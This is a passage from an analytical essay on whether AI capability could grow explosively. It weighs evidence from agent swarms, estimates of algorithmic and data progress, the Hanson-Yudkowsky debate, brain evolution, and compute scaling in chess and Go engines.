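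Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents once the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. But the study used only 20 problems each for software faults and command-line work, and its newest models, such as GPT-5, are now more than a year old. Later figures from Anthropic, collected by R&D World (2026), show Claude Mythos 5 scoring 88.0% alone and 93.3% in a team on a hard web-search benchmark. Working in a team cut its failures by nearly half, even though its score alone was already far above 45%. The figures don't include costs, so some of the gain may come from extra compute.

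Newer comparisons with controlled budgets mostly favour the single agent or show a tie. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent made the same number of model calls on 134 simulated household tasks. The team succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often, a difference well within chance. Even with two to three times as much compute, the team only tied. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared the two in customer service under the same spending limit. In telephone support with one of Google's small models, the single agent resolved 34% of cases and the team resolved 12%. They tied without the limit, so the team's problem in this case was how much it spent on coordination. With a different model handling airline cases, the two performed similarly.

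*SwarmBench* (2026), by contrast, found that a swarm beat a single agent on three of four tasks, even when the single agent kept revising its work until it had spent as much as the swarm. One of its explanations is that the swarm's coordinator could use helper models with different strengths, which a team of identical copies doesn't have.

Dividing a problem can also divide the knowledge needed to solve it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates, and distributed the facts so that the ones all four shared pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. For most of the models tested, groups were right in only 17% to 36% of cases, but groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85%. The loss therefore depends on the model, and much of it might disappear with superintelligent agents. Training could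 also reduce it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts to make agents co-operate, and OpenAI has since begun training some of its models alongside other agents.

### Naam's argument about agent swarms

These teams are tiny next to the millions of AI researchers that people imagine in an intelligence explosion. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that even a billion copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help the group solve harder problems. In an earlier post, he argued that AI's feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

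Naam ranks diminishing returns by severity. With a power law at exponent 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. At 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse, because every tenfold increase in input adds only the same fixed amount, and sub-logarithmic returns are worse still, because each tenfold increase adds less than the last. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams shows returns of these last two kinds. Forecasters assume much higher returns. By his account, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6, which corresponds to an exponent (λ) of about 1.4.

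Other evidence supports the pattern he describes. *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain from teamwork came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but teams of ten or thirty caught up when they had longer. The article also covers OpenAI's announcement that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. He gave teamwork less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of it.

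A search in theoretical physics gave similar results. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), swarms did better than isolated agents with the same instructions and tools. On the main score, 5 agents reached 7.06 in 8.4 hours, 18 agents reached 10.56 in two hours, and 48 agents reached 10.76 in one hour. Going from 18 to 48 agents halved the time but barely changed the score. Each result comes from a single run, though, and another campaign with 18 agents reached only 4.39.

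However, Understanding AI reports Ord's estimate that swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, have a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as human teams. That looks much better than logarithmic, but Ord and Naam measure different things. λ describes how quickly work gets done. At λ = 0.6, ten times as many agents finish a given job in a quarter of the time, for two and a half times the total cost. This is compatible with Anthropic's result that the smaller teams eventually caught up. Naam's curves describe how high the score ends up, and a score that can't exceed 100% has to flatten. The difference between his curves and the λ in a growth model therefore doesn't measure the model's error.

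Naam's argument still matters if progress in AI depends on ideas that no number of today's models would find. Understanding AI suggests that speed can still turn into capability, because a swarm that runs AI experiments sooner makes the next model smarter, even though the swarm itself doesn't improve. Understanding AI also describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat single agents even when the single agents had plenty of time, and only a team completed one of the tasks. The examples are few, but if the result holds more widely, teams can do more than save time.

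### Training for longer or thinking for longer

A developer can also use extra compute to train a better model or to let the existing one reason for longer about each problem. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI, surveys techniques for trading compute between training and inference (running a trained model). With most of them, roughly a tenfold increase in one could replace roughly a tenfold increase in the other. Repeated sampling allowed much larger trades when answers were easy to check.

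Whether it takes less compute to train a model more or to let it think for longer depends on how often it will run. Suppose one model takes a million units of compute to train and one unit per task, and another takes 100,000 to train but needs ten units per task to do equally well. The second uses less compute in total for up to 100,000 tasks, and the first uses less beyond that. A developer planning to run millions of AI researchers would therefore usually prefer to put more compute into training, while someone with a single very hard problem might do better to let a less-trained model think for longer.

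Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have moved a lot of the spending to inference. In a series of posts, Ord (2025) separated these models' gains on three benchmarks into improvement from the new training and improvement from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains. The training still mattered because it enabled the models to use the extra thinking, but the split means that users pay for most of the improvement again every time they run the model. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises a related essay by Ord, in which he argues that the cost of running AI agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

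Longer thinking also needs the same chips as parallel copies. Using ten times as much computing power on each attempt leaves enough for only a tenth as many attempts. When success is rare and easy to recognise, longer thinking is worthwhile only if it makes each attempt more than ten times as likely to succeed.

### Which tasks turn capacity into results

Extra copies are most useful when a task splits into separate pieces and someone can check each piece. Finding security flaws in software is close to ideal. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone on assigned sections found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws found by the forum group were outside those assigned sections. Excluding them, the two methods found about as many flaws per token, so most of the benefit of copies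 in this case didn't require teamwork. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, which suggests that many more remained for additional agents to find.

Copies help much less with work where each agent has to build on what the others have done. In Anthropic's game experiment, the older models merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes into the final program as the swarm grew from 10 agents to 80. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Faster thinking is the only kind of capacity that shortens a task consisting of one long chain of reasoning, and when the holdup is a slow experiment, faster thinking doesn't help either.

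AI research is a mixture of these. Its experiments are often easy to score and many can run at once, but some take weeks, and the choice of what to try next depends on the results. Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold gain. I expect superintelligent researchers would lose less to duplication and poor teamwork than current agents do, so a λ measured today would be a poor guide to theirs. They would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

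Trammell proposes measuring this directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to make a small language model train more efficiently. The group size at which progress levels off would show how many researchers AI development can make use of now. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can rise.

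## How much have better algorithms and architectures added?

Trammell's test would have AI agents make a small language model cheaper to train. Human researchers have been doing this since the early 2010s, and their record is the best evidence available on how much better design can add. Researchers measure the gain indirectly, by estimating how much of the improvement in AI systems came from more compute and attributing the rest to "algorithmic progress". They have a lot to subtract, since by the figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The remainder also includes gains from better training data, so the term is loose.

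### How to get a yearly factor

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Cunningham and colleagues' factor of 700 for matching GPT-2 covers seven years, so the compute required fell by an average factor of about 2.55 a year (the seventh root of 700), halving roughly every nine months.

With only a few models to compare, this method can give absurd answers. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 244 million a year. More likely, OpenAI simply trained its model more efficiently than xAI did.

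The other method fits one formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a known scaling law:

loss = *E* + *a*/*N*^*x* + *b*/*D*^*y*.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The other letters are constants. The team assumed that each year has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed factors, and looked for the factors that best fitted 231 models from 2012 to 2023.

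Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data (*N* × *D*), so gains in the two multiply. For example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight. The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round up to three. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or yearly factors of 6.3 to 1.8.

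This method assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could substantially bias the result. If the developers with the best methods also have the most compute, the formula can't easily separate the effects of the two. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper and accepts that growth might be as much as nine times slower than he estimated.

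### Why the estimates disagree

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict a very large amount of text. In post-training, it learns to be useful, for instance by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, but several newer estimates try to include both stages.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running models at a fixed benchmark score and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of successive years. Ho's list for Epoch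 AI adds a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.8 to 6.3; with updated data, 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training, judged by combined benchmarks | 6; other methods gave 10 and 20 | 2 to 50 for the main method |
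| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted mean) | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Running open models at a fixed score | About 3 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | About 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Patel and Han, September 2026 | Pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.65 |

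The intervals are of different kinds. Patel and Han's covers one standard deviation of the noise in a single experiment, while Ho's figure of 10 is a personal judgement with an 80% interval. The range for the price estimate is a 90% interval for one science benchmark, taken from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Post-training accounts for some of the disagreement. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. His own estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year across all training is therefore compatible with a threefold annual rise in pre-training alone. But there is very little public information on how much compute developers use for post-training, so this part of the estimate is the weakest.

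Catching up is also easier than moving ahead. A developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, which inflates catch-up estimates. Distillation needs a better model to copy, so it can't by itself produce a system better than the best existing one. MIRI's estimate is therefore a better guide to how quickly other developers could match the first superintelligence than to how quickly that system could surpass itself.

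### A few changes that pay off at scale

A tenfold efficiency gain each year seems too large for the changes researchers have made. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes produced the gains. They began by removing one improvement at a time (an ablation) and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as one with the older design, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements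 the team could not test brought the total to about 76, compared with the formula-based estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some improvements become more valuable as compute grows. Their most important comparison was between two architectures, the LSTM and the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. They trained both at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers.

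Because of that small difference, when a transformer gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times the compute, to match it. The transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023, even for a transformer without the later refinements. Those refinements barely changed the exponent, so their benefit stays about the same at any scale.

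The other change that depended on scale was a better way of dividing compute between model size and training text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a hundredfold increase in compute meant a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 showed that both should grow about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, assuming that developers had been following the older rule.

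Their reconstruction therefore looks like this:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Combined | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the last group's factor of 2.6 over eleven years is only about 9% a year. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small improvements might account for the difference.

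The estimate extrapolates a long way, from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to a 2023 budget of about 10²². If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the combined gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Across that range of exponents, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still account for most of the gain on the logarithmic scale. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

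Mixture-of-experts models, which are in the last group, might belong with the changes that depend on scale. In these models, each token uses only part of the network. Gundlach and colleagues treated the benefit as a constant factor of two. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times at large scales, and in both the advantage kept rising with compute.

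### Why better designs need more compute

The test for a qualitative improvement was whether *g*, the compute the old design needs divided by the compute the new one needs, keeps growing as tasks get harder. If we treat better text prediction as the harder task, the transformer passes, while most of the refinements since 2017 seem to reduce the compute needed by a fixed factor. When *g* grows, as it does with the transformer, the gain in efficiency depends on the level of performance chosen, which makes *A* ambiguous.

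The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they assume a constant twofold benefit. The models are the same in both comparisons, and the gain over LSTMs can keep growing as compute increases, without any new inventions.

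Suppose two developers adopted the transformer in 2017. One never bought another chip and got a single large saving. The other quadrupled its compute every year, and each increase widened its advantage over an LSTM developer with the same budget. Economists would call design and capacity complements, because more of one makes the other more useful.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show how complements can stall progress. Suppose that a training run has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up, so that

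1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of time. If the two parts of a run use the same amount of compute at first and AI researchers improve only one of them, the whole run can never become more than twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of training compute could also hold back capabilities. In the extreme case, a new design has no advantage below a certain scale, so a developer who can't reach that scale gains nothing from inventing it. The evidence falls well short of this extreme. Even at 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues find that better algorithms might have cut the compute needed by a factor of 20. But that is less than the 32-fold increase in computing power that Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give in a decade.

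Compute also affects which designs researchers notice. An idea that will matter greatly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that many ideas do the opposite, looking good in small tests and then disappointing in large ones.

Some design changes save almost no compute in small models but let large ones use more of it. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of model research, because very large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a similar problem with long documents. The original transformer could in principle process text of any length, but beyond a certain point it needed so much memory that the chips sat almost idle. A change in 2019 made longer texts practical but lowered quality somewhat, and later versions recovered most of the loss.

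The historical rate of efficiency gains is probably too optimistic for a superintelligence working on a fixed stock of chips, because it depended on growing compute. Forethought compared the two cases using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Efficiency doubled about every seven months with growing compute budgets, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the slower progress came from adopting the transformer. However, Forethought points out that a superintelligence would start with far more compute than earlier researchers had. There could be untested designs that only work at that scale, though nobody knows how many.

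### How much of the progress was data?

A transformer trained on carefully chosen text can do much better than the same transformer trained on random web pages. That improvement is usually counted as algorithmic progress, and Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it makes up a large part of the total. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that far outperforms Meta's older Llama 2 even though the two have nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 learned from large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, many of them written by other models.

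Millidge relied on his experience in the field and acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence. He proposed an experiment that would train old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute. About a year later, Patel and Han ran a version of it. They combined model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

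Multiplying those two savings gives 44, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data (a factor of 1.57 a year for six years). As in the ablations, the gains partly overlapped.

These results support Millidge for small models, but they may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has to be selective because it has little capacity, while a large one can learn from nearly everything. Forethought cites a study that found it is best not to filter the data at all when there is enough compute. The experiment also left out post-training and text written by AI models, so it tested only part of Millidge's claim.

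Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the gain to an architecture, but their results seem to be weak evidence against him. They measured how well models predict ordinary web text, which training data aimed at mathematics exams would do little to improve, and their experiments didn't vary the data. Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. He notes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs that need scale.

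If Millidge is right, the source of the data matters. Some of it is worked examples that developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write, and experts can't demonstrate skills that no expert has. Filtering the web also has limits, because there is only one web. Beyond the human level, improvements in data would have to come mostly from problems whose answers a machine can check or from material that AI systems produce themselves. Patel and Han did not test how well such material works.

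### A few big insights or thousands of small ones?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. They disagreed partly about what progress consists of.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve one another until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted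 that a few more key ideas would have saved it. He thought most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky put more weight on differences in basic design and on how directly a competitor's output feeds back into its own structure. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better computer mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't change the engineer's brain.

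Text-prediction results since 2012 support the view that progress comes from big insights, since a single architecture, the transformer, accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The benchmark results are closer to Hanson's view. There, better datasets saved more compute than all the changes to the models, and those datasets came from many groups finding better ways to collect and filter text. The transformer's large advantage also depended on chips that a whole industry supplied.

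Hanson also listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, though he expected information leaks to reduce the leader's advantage. The transformer was a very lumpy design change, but Google published it, and its competitors soon built on it. A big insight therefore gives its discoverer a lasting lead only if they can keep it secret.

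None of this tests Yudkowsky's point about feedback, because people designed the transformer, which did not then design its own successor. Two large changes in eleven years are also too few to estimate how often a much better designer would find another.

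## What do brains, chess and Go show about returns to more intelligence?

The evolution of the human brain and the history of computer chess may show whether minds get steadily harder to improve, and both records are much longer than that of language models. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains for millions of years, and chess programs have kept getting stronger in the nearly three decades since one first beat the world champion in a match.

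### Did better brains get harder to evolve?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the fossil record to argue against steeply diminishing returns. If each improvement to a brain took ten times as much work as the last, evolution should have become extremely slow long before it produced people. By his dates, *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took only 1.8 million years to evolve into us.

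Yudkowsky acknowledges that the three species are arbitrary markers, so the intervals mean nothing unless we know how much the brain improved in each, and he has no measurement of that. But he argues that brain size, tools, campfires and throat shapes (a clue to speech) all seem to have advanced at a roughly steady or slightly increasing rate. If returns had been falling, he adds, other species should have had time to nearly catch up with us. He contrasts complex language, which only humans have, with poison, which many animals have without any being far ahead of the rest.

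A harder problem is that selection for better brains may have become much stronger once our ancestors competed mainly through their brains. Steady progress per million years could then be consistent with falling returns. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its carrier's fitness, roughly the expected number of surviving offspring, by a fraction *s*, it has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of *N*, this spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

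In a population of 10,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has a 2% chance of spreading through it, which takes about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years at 25 years per generation. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% has a 0.2% chance and takes 460,000 years. If the benefits of successive mutations had shrunk like that, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

But the calculation is about fitness, and an AI developer cares about problem-solving ability. Yudkowsky concedes that a tiny gain in ability can bring a large gain in offspring if everyone prefers the partner who seems even slightly the cleverest. Ability could then have become harder to improve while the fitness benefit of each step stayed high. He thinks only a "baroque" reading of the evidence would show diminishing returns. That seems too strong, because nobody has measured how much cleverer each step made our ancestors.

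### Size or organisation?

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not a hundred times, and Yudkowsky takes this as evidence against models in which every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It does count against the extreme versions of those models. But a fourfold increase is two doublings, so the evidence also fits a milder law in which each doubling adds a fixed amount of intelligence, provided that the gap between *Australopithecus* and us is about two such amounts, which we have no scale to check.

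His argument from energy is more informative. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking had little value, natural selection should have kept the saving, and brains should have shrunk as their organisation improved. Instead they grew, so better organisation must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as the transformer made extra compute more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

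Yudkowsky thinks the human brain owes its abilities mostly to its organisation. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human one, human brains would probably have evolved much sooner. This assumes that nothing else kept brains small. Limited food might have, since a larger brain needs more energy. The birth canal might have too, and Yudkowsky mentions it as a possible limit on human head size.

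He also observes that the human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with a larger prefrontal cortex and "any number of neural tweaks" but no new organs. His explanation is that a gene that helps only in the presence of a second gene can't spread until the second is common, so complex machinery takes a long time to evolve, however strong the selection. A few hundred thousand generations allowed time for many small adjustments but probably not for a redesign. If he is right, an old design with four times the tissue and a lot of tuning was enough to get from an ape's mind to ours. This mildly supports the view that AI could make large gains without a new architecture.

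Brain size looks less important when living people are compared. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and measured IQ at about 0.3, so size statistically accounts for about 9% of the variation in IQ, and someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 4.5 points higher on a typical test. Some of that correlation may reflect childhood nutrition or disease. The mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, apparently did not need a brain even twice the normal size. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

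This evidence favours organisation over size, but only within a narrow range of brain sizes. Yudkowsky infers that a brain 25% larger doesn't automatically produce superintelligence, because some living people have brains that large and aren't superintelligent. Human brains don't vary enough in size to show what one ten times as large would do.

### Culture, and what natural selection rewarded

No single person could build a Moon rocket from nothing. People outnumber chimpanzees, talk to one another and write things down, and each of these explains part of what our species can do. The more they explain, the less we can attribute to better brains.

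A sceptic could argue that a species learns to accumulate knowledge only once. An AI system that surpassed us couldn't cross that threshold again, so its advantage over people might be much smaller than ours over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain, so culture can't fully explain our advantage over them. He also suspects that people are only just over the threshold, since we share knowledge slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy entire skills. The printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing did, which is odd if writing had already given us most of the benefits of sharing knowledge.

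The first step over a threshold can still be worth more than all the later steps. Yudkowsky himself suggests that a thousand beings who accumulate a little knowledge might outdo a hundred million who accumulate none, but that a thousand who accumulate it perfectly might not outdo a hundred million who accumulate a little. He admits that records of growth can hardly settle the matter. Present AI systems learn from human writing, so they already have much of the benefit of culture. They could still gain by sharing knowledge among themselves faster and more completely.

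Natural selection also favored inventiveness only when it led to more surviving offspring, and even exceptional inventiveness doesn't guarantee that (von Neumann had one child). The absence of chimpanzee technology therefore doesn't show that inventive minds are hard to reach in small steps, because the ancestors of chimpanzees may have gained no reproductive advantage from being slightly more inventive. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for useful problem-solving, so AI may improve more gradually than the jump in technological ability from apes to humans suggests. Selecting for ability directly could also make AI research more efficient than evolution.

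### Chess and Go beyond the best humans

Unlike fossils, games provide a score. Progress in computer chess looks steady on the logarithmic Elo scale. Alan Turing published the first program that could play a full game in 1951, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since then. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Deep Blue was a supercomputer, and ordinary PCs took longer to catch up. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1,631. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) estimates that PCs reached Kasparov's level, about 2,860, around 2006. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives the top rating on the Swedish list in July 2020 as 3,558, and Grace knows of no particular upper bound.

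These figures imply gains of about 56 points a year before PCs reached Kasparov's level and 50 points a year afterwards. The comparison is rough because it combines human and computer ratings, and the hardware improved throughout. Still, passing the best humans seems to have made little difference to the pace. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, also found gains of about 50 points a year over four decades. Progress was less even over shorter periods, and her data show a large jump around 2008 and almost no gain in the next five years.

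Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, is still improving. According to its developers, version 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15, versions 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 over the previous major version, and version 19 gained up to 44, for a total of up to 186. But matches between versions of one program exaggerate progress. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Stockfish's own tests showed a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13, while a rating list that included many other engines showed only 379. With the same discount, the recent gain would be about 110 points.

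Chess may also be running out of room. Schröder, in *Diary STC rating list*, gives results for a January 2026 version of Stockfish against other strong engines. It won 8,937 games, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. Although it won more than six times as often as it lost, the draws kept its score down to 64%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. When strong players draw most of their games, even a perfect player can't get far ahead on this scale. On the September 2026 list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines, the top three programs for a chess variant with shuffled starting positions are within 20 points of one another. (Their ratings of about 4,100 are on a different scale from the Swedish ones.)

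In Go, by contrast, Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is one extra piece that the weaker player places on the board at the start. But progress was uneven. In a series of prize matches against strong young players, the handicap the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another three years it didn't fall at all.

In December 2014, the blog post *the new chess world champion* estimated that Go's greater depth might keep human players ahead of computers for another 99 years, but said they shouldn't count on it because computer chess had advanced through better algorithms as well as speed. Fifteen months later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Because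 AlphaGo Zero won every game, the score shows that the gap in skill was large but not how large.

### What a doubling of compute buys

Researchers can run an old program on a new machine, or a new program on an old one, so games also help separate the effects of capacity and design. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against one another, each searching a different number of moves ahead. Grace reports that each extra level of search added about 200 rating points up to a rating of 2,000, and fewer above it. Each extra level takes about six times the speed, so the gain below 2,000 was roughly 77 points per doubling of speed. *The new chess world champion* put the gain at about 30 points per doubling by 2014, down from 50 ten years earlier.

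Hippke made a more detailed measurement with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. He had it play a copy of itself that had half as much computing time, then repeated the match with less and less time for both. The table groups his twelve doublings into three blocks of four, so each block covers a sixteenfold increase in compute. The last column shows how much each doubling multiplied the program's odds against a fixed opponent.

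| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points per doubling | Change in odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 225 | × 3.6 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 101 | × 1.8 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 24 | × 1.15 |

Kasparov's level is near the start of the second row. Above that level, the first sixteenfold increase in compute added about 400 points and the next added fewer than 100. Individual steps are unreliable because Hippke played only about 100 games for each at the higher levels of compute, but the decline is much too large to be noise.

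Part of the decline may be specific to Stockfish. Another engine, Houdini 3, gained more than 70 points per doubling until it reached about four million positions a move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 points at around one million. Hippke notes that Stockfish's developers test most changes in very fast games, which gives them a reason to make the program play well when it can search few positions. The high rate of draws probably explains some of the rest.

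Go programs from before AlphaGo showed the same pattern. According to Grace's sources, doubling the computing power added around 100 points, enough for a program to win about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power, and the gain shrank with further doublings. A network of computers without fast shared memory gained less from extra computing power than a single machine did, similar to the losses in teams of AI agents that have to send messages to one another.

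### New programs on old machines

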